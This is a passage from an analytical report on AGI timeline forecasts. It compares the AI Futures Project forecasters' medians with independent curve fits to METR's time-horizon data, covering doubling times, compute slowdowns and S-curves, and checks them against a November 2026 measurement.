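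### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians

The table shows the two forecasters' overall medians for AGI, meaning TED-AI. The AI Futures Project published the dates up to January 2026. The April 2026 dates are calculated by subtracting roughly 1.5 years, which is how far the team said its medians had moved.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: the benchmarks-and-gaps argument. Lifland: the *AI 2027* models, with an allowance for flaws |
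| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | A conversation with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The AI Futures Model, adjusted by judgement |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding and a shorter doubling time |
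| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Uplift and revenue trends |
| November 2026 | Around 2028 | Around 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The last row is approximate. A 35% chance of TED-AI before 2028 implies a median somewhat after the start of 2028, and a 65% chance implies a median somewhat before it.

Forecasters' judgement changed some of these dates as much as the models did. In January 2026, Lifland put TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier than the model did, although he put AC later. He thought the model overestimated the time between the two milestones because it left out AI's effect on chip research and the wider economy.

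The November revision was by far Lifland's largest, at about five years. Over the whole period, his median moved from 2031 to 2035 and then to around 2028, while Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and back to roughly 2028.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both made even larger revisions before METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, judging by the 30% chance he gave for arrival by 2040, and it had fallen to 2027 by December 2022. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, after he badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and reached 2032 in December 2024.

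## Independent re-fits of the time-horizon data

Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project have also fitted curves to METR's measurements. Their central estimates of when AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% success range from late 2027 to 2033, and some of their curves never reach month-long tasks.

### Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time

In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the trend for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* gives doubling times of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He thought the 2025 figure might reflect a single jump when OpenAI released o3 in April, followed by growth closer to the old pace.

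He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. At that pace, the 50% horizon would reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028, and the 80% horizon would reach a month of work after four years, in August 2029. Four years is about 8.6 doublings at 170 days each. The other dates in the table are rough calculations that assume the same 8.6 doublings and vary only the doubling time.

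| Average doubling time | 80% horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|
| 210 days, the long-run pace | Summer 2030 |
| 170 days, Greenblatt's forecast | August 2029 |
| 135 days, the 2025 pace | October 2028 |
| 85 days, if doublings shrink quickly | August 2027 |

Greenblatt gave the 85-day case a 10% or 15% chance, and thought Kokotajlo gave it about 35%. A constant doubling time still fitted the data well. He also thought that people need extra skills for projects lasting several months rather than a week, but few new skills to go from months to years. He therefore expected doublings to get much easier only beyond a few months, and expected that point to come later for AIs than for people.

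Greenblatt estimated that, after reaching a one-month horizon, AI would take about two more years to automate research engineering and another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. He cut his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. At the beginning of 2025, he had thought heavier use of reinforcement learning could well raise the 50% horizon to eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached about two and a quarter hours.

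One reader asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of a single model, GPT-5, which OpenAI might have built to be cheap to run. Greenblatt's later estimate supported the objection: by the following spring, he put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, which would move his August 2029 date a year and a half earlier.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, Greenblatt used the time-horizon trend to test Anthropic's forecast of AI at the level of Nobel laureates in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. He put the chance of this at around 6%. The trend pointed to a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, whereas Anthropic's date seemed to require fully automated research engineering by then. Progressively shorter doubling times could close that gap only if the speed-up took almost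 full effect within the next two doublings. Greenblatt thought someone could fit such a curve to the past data, but only by tuning its parameters to make it bend in the right place.

### Easily checked software tasks

By April 2026, Greenblatt believed that doubling times had already begun to shrink for one kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) is about software engineering (SWE) tasks that an AI can easily check and that need few new ideas, such as writing a drop-in replacement for an existing program. Greenblatt estimated that at the beginning of March, public models had a 50% horizon between a month and several years on these tasks, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. He had expected horizons on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, but now thought the ratio was around 20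 and could be well over 100.

The explanation is that an AI can write tests and then revise its program until they pass. It will make poor decisions along the way, but the tests expose many of them and the AI can try again. If it recovers from mistakes reliably enough, a longer project only takes more rounds of testing and revision. This is the AI Futures Project's argument that each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the last, applied to work where mistakes are unusually easy to find.

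Greenblatt tested AIs on two software projects that would each take people between three and 30 years. The AIs did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code quality was low and they occasionally had to be prompted to keep going. On a hard AI research task, which was also easy to check but needed good ideas, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

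These results show very long horizons, but they don't directly show that doubling times are shrinking. Nobody has the series of measurements on such tasks needed to calculate successive doubling times. A 20-fold gap is 4.3 doublings, and it could exist because the tasks have always been easier for AI, with horizons on them growing at the same rate as on METR's. The gap between the 50% and 90% horizons is better evidence. Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, with a 90% horizon of only hours or days. On METR's early-2025 curves, the 90% horizon was about a ninth of the 50% one. Lifland expected success rates to fall this slowly with task length as a horizon heads towards infinity. But they would also fall slowly if the tasks varied a great deal in difficulty, and Greenblatt thinks such variation accounts for most of the failures.

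The change, together with faster progress in general, roughly doubled his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to a little under 30%. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had both beaten his expectations, and he expected a large increase in training compute during 2026. He did not raise the probability further because most AI research either requires expensive experiments or depends on judgement, which he saw improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks.

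His median for what he calls AI research parity was early 2031. Parity is the point at which a company would do better to fire everyone in AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was about a year earlier. Parity is somewhat easier to reach than full automation, so the 2031 date is not directly comparable with his August 2025 figures.

### Slower growth in computing power

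Greenblatt expected growth in computing power to slow within about three years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how such a slowdown would affect the time horizon. Becker works at METR, so their work is not entirely independent of it.

Like the AI Futures Model, theirs uses effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, and computing power is the only thing that limits experiments. Since horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model makes one proportional to the other:

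future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If the growth rate of computing power halves, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

Whitfill and his co-authors fitted this to OpenAI alone, the company with the most data on both quantities. They reconstructed its research computing from 2018 to 2025, partly from tax filings, and used its own spending projections up to 2030. Projected growth stays near the past rate until about 2028 and then falls below it. For the years after 2030, they assumed growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate.

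The 50% horizon reaches one month in 2029 with a constant doubling time and in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% success, the slowdown delays the one-month horizon by seven years. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its doublings fall after 2028, when each one takes longer.

Whitfill and colleagues looked for supporting evidence in two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Across 30 data points, the horizon grew roughly as the 0.45 power of training compute, so doubling the horizon by scale alone would take about 4.6 times as much compute. The fit was good, but the points flattened slightly at the top. When they allowed for that flattening, their estimate of the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

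The weakest assumption is that computing power alone limits research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of computing power still slows the horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could matter more, because their numbers and ability can grow much faster than a company can hire. The paper states that its model rules out AI accelerating its own progress through software alone. METR's evidence that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress counts against the assumption.

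That does not refute the model outright, because the model also includes computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli thought Anthropic might have increased. Davidson also notes that some better algorithms may emerge only at larger training scales. If so, slower growth in computing power would hold back research no matter how much labour AI supplied.

The 2033 date is also too late on the model's own assumptions. Even if the 50% horizon doubles only every seven months from the level METR measured in November 2026, it would reach a month in mid-2028, around when the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown should therefore delay this milestone by months, not four years. It still matters for longer horizons and higher success rates. If the 80% horizon is about seven hours, it needs another 4.6 doublings to reach a month, which would take until mid-2029 at the same pace.

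### Four curves through the same data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss reanalyzed the results on individual tasks using a model from educational testing. The model puts students and exam questions on one scale, with the AIs as students and METR's tasks as questions. Harder tasks tend to be longer, but Moss let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, whereas METR's method treats them as equally hard.

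Moss then fitted four curves for how ability grows over time, using the January 2026 task set and models up to GPT-5.2. The first has a constant doubling time of about 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The second is quadratic, with the number of doublings per year rising steadily, as in titotal's quadexp. The third is a power law, which can bend either way, and the fourth is S-shaped, with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals in brackets.

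| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doublings | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-shaped | Almost never | Almost never |

The two accelerating curves reach a one-month time horizon eight and ten months earlier than a curve with a constant doubling time, and a 125-year horizon 25 and 31 months earlier. Moss points out that the intervals are too narrow because they treat the human completion times as exact.

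The dates are harder to compare with other forecasts than the gaps between the dates are. If the time horizon starts at Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and doubles every 4.3 months, it reaches a month of 167 working hours in September 2027, a year before Moss's date. Counting a month around the clock, as about 730 hours, would account for nine months of the difference. The 125-year dates are also much earlier than 2042, the date a reader got from the AI Futures Model with constant doublings. That forecast starts from a slower pace at 80% success and assumes that research inputs grow more slowly in the 2030s.

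Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, the type used in the *AI 2027* forecast. Fitting it hardly moved the estimated date from where Moss's initial assumptions had placed it, so the measurements contained almost no information about when the horizon would become infinite. The power-law fit gave no evidence that doublings were taking longer.

Thomas Kwa replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well overall, but none fitted well around a bend just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024). Tomas Korenblit then fitted two straight lines that met in early 2024. A standard method of weighting competing models gave this version 64% of the weight against a single line, which Korenblit considered nearly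 a tie. Such a bend supports using the recent doubling time but doesn't imply that later doublings will be shorter.

### How uncertain the horizons are

Moss's other main finding is that forecast dates at 80% success, the level the AI Futures Project uses, depend on how the 80% horizon is defined. It could mean the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of tasks picked at random. The second is much shorter, because the hardest tasks lower the success rate more than the easiest raise it. With a constant doubling time, switching from the first definition to the second moves the date for month-long tasks from February 2029 to October 2030. On the quadratic curve, the date moves from February 2028 to January 2029.

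The size of this gap is disputed. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5. Moss estimated about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and five minutes for random tasks. Alex Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, agreed that random tasks are the right basis, but his own model produced horizons about twice METR's for recent leading AIs. He suspected that Moss's figure for random tasks was low because the human times for many tasks are only guesses. He had heard that, for tasks where METR had both a guess and a measurement, only about 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time. Going from five minutes to 110 takes 4.5 doublings, or 19 months at Moss's pace, so the choice between average and random tasks matters more than the choice between a constant and a shrinking doubling time does for month-long tasks.

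Estimates of the 50% horizon are less contentious. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that one correction could lower the horizon by about 30% for the best models, though the reduction might be anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% cut equals about half a doubling, which delays forecast dates by about two months at the recent pace. In the newest of these re-analyses, from late November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring dates forward by a similar amount.

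METR may have assigned its stronger human testers to its harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. Strong testers finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the newest models' estimated horizons would be too low. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the measured one.

Moss's model assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, but Fithian found that it barely rises between two and 30 minutes. If ability had improved steadily, the horizon should therefore have grown quickly through that range and more slowly after it. Instead, on METR's old tasks, the horizon rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 289 for Opus 4.5 in nine months. That is one doubling every 3.9 months, compared with an average of 5.4 months on the same tasks since 2023. Underlying ability may therefore have accelerated more than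 the horizons show.

### Curves that level off

Moss included the S-shaped curve mostly for completeness, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued for one in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* An S-curve accelerates until an inflection point, then slows towards a ceiling. They fitted theirs to the 15 leading models in METR's older data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. Kwa and colleagues had tried the same shape and put the inflection far in the future. Ge and the Bastanis put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

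Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measured fit. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and his co-authors minimised errors in minutes, so a ten-minute miss counts as much for GPT-2, which managed tasks of a few seconds, as for GPT-5. As a result, their curve depends almost entirely on the last few models. Their S-curve had a far smaller error than METR's exponential on this measure, but they acknowledged that the comparison was unfair.

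Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, in this case June 2025. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes in August, so the implied ceiling is roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the data, had already reached 4.8 hours on METR's old tasks.

The paper's preferred model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that companies began training models to do with o1 in 2024. The first curve has its inflection in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The product of two such curves can look exponential for years if one technology takes off as the other matures. This combined curve stays close to METR's long-run trend until about July 2026 and then levels off. The trend stood at about five hours by then,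 and each part can at most double after its inflection, so the ceiling must be below 20 hours.

Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They said continued exponential growth was also plausible, and they wanted models to be judged by how well they forecast later data. Their model allows for another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, which would add a third S-curve and postpone the ceiling. But with that addition, the model no longer predicts when growth will stop.

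### Which fits the 2026 data contradict

The table compares the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 with what the earlier fits imply for the same month. All the figures except METR's measurement are rough calculations from the published doubling times and dates.

| Fit | Growth | 50% horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, one S-curve | Levels off after mid-2025 | 4 hours |
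| Ge and colleagues, two S-curves | Levels off after mid-2026 | 7 hours or less |
| Whitfill and colleagues | About 7 months per doubling, slower after 2028 | 7 to 11 hours |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 170 days per doubling | 16 hours |
| METR's measurement | – | 27 hours |
| Moss, constant doublings | 4.3 months per doubling | 37 hours |
| Moss, quadratic | Doublings shrink gradually | About 50 hours |

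Both levelling-off curves and the slow pace that Whitfill et al. assumed before 2028 give time horizons that are too low, even allowing for METR's usual twofold margin of error. Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time is within the margin of error but probably too slow. Cotra's January guess of a 24-hour time horizon at the end of the year was closer, though models passed it a month early.

Both of Moss's curves fall within the same margin of error. The measurement is slightly closer to the constant-doubling curve, but the curves differ by a factor of only 1.3, which is too small for METR's tests to detect. If the published dates for the quadratic curve hold, it would not be four times as high as the constant-doubling curve until early 2028. The horizon would then be about three working months on the constant-doubling curve and a working year on the quadratic one, and METR would need tasks of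 that length to distinguish them.
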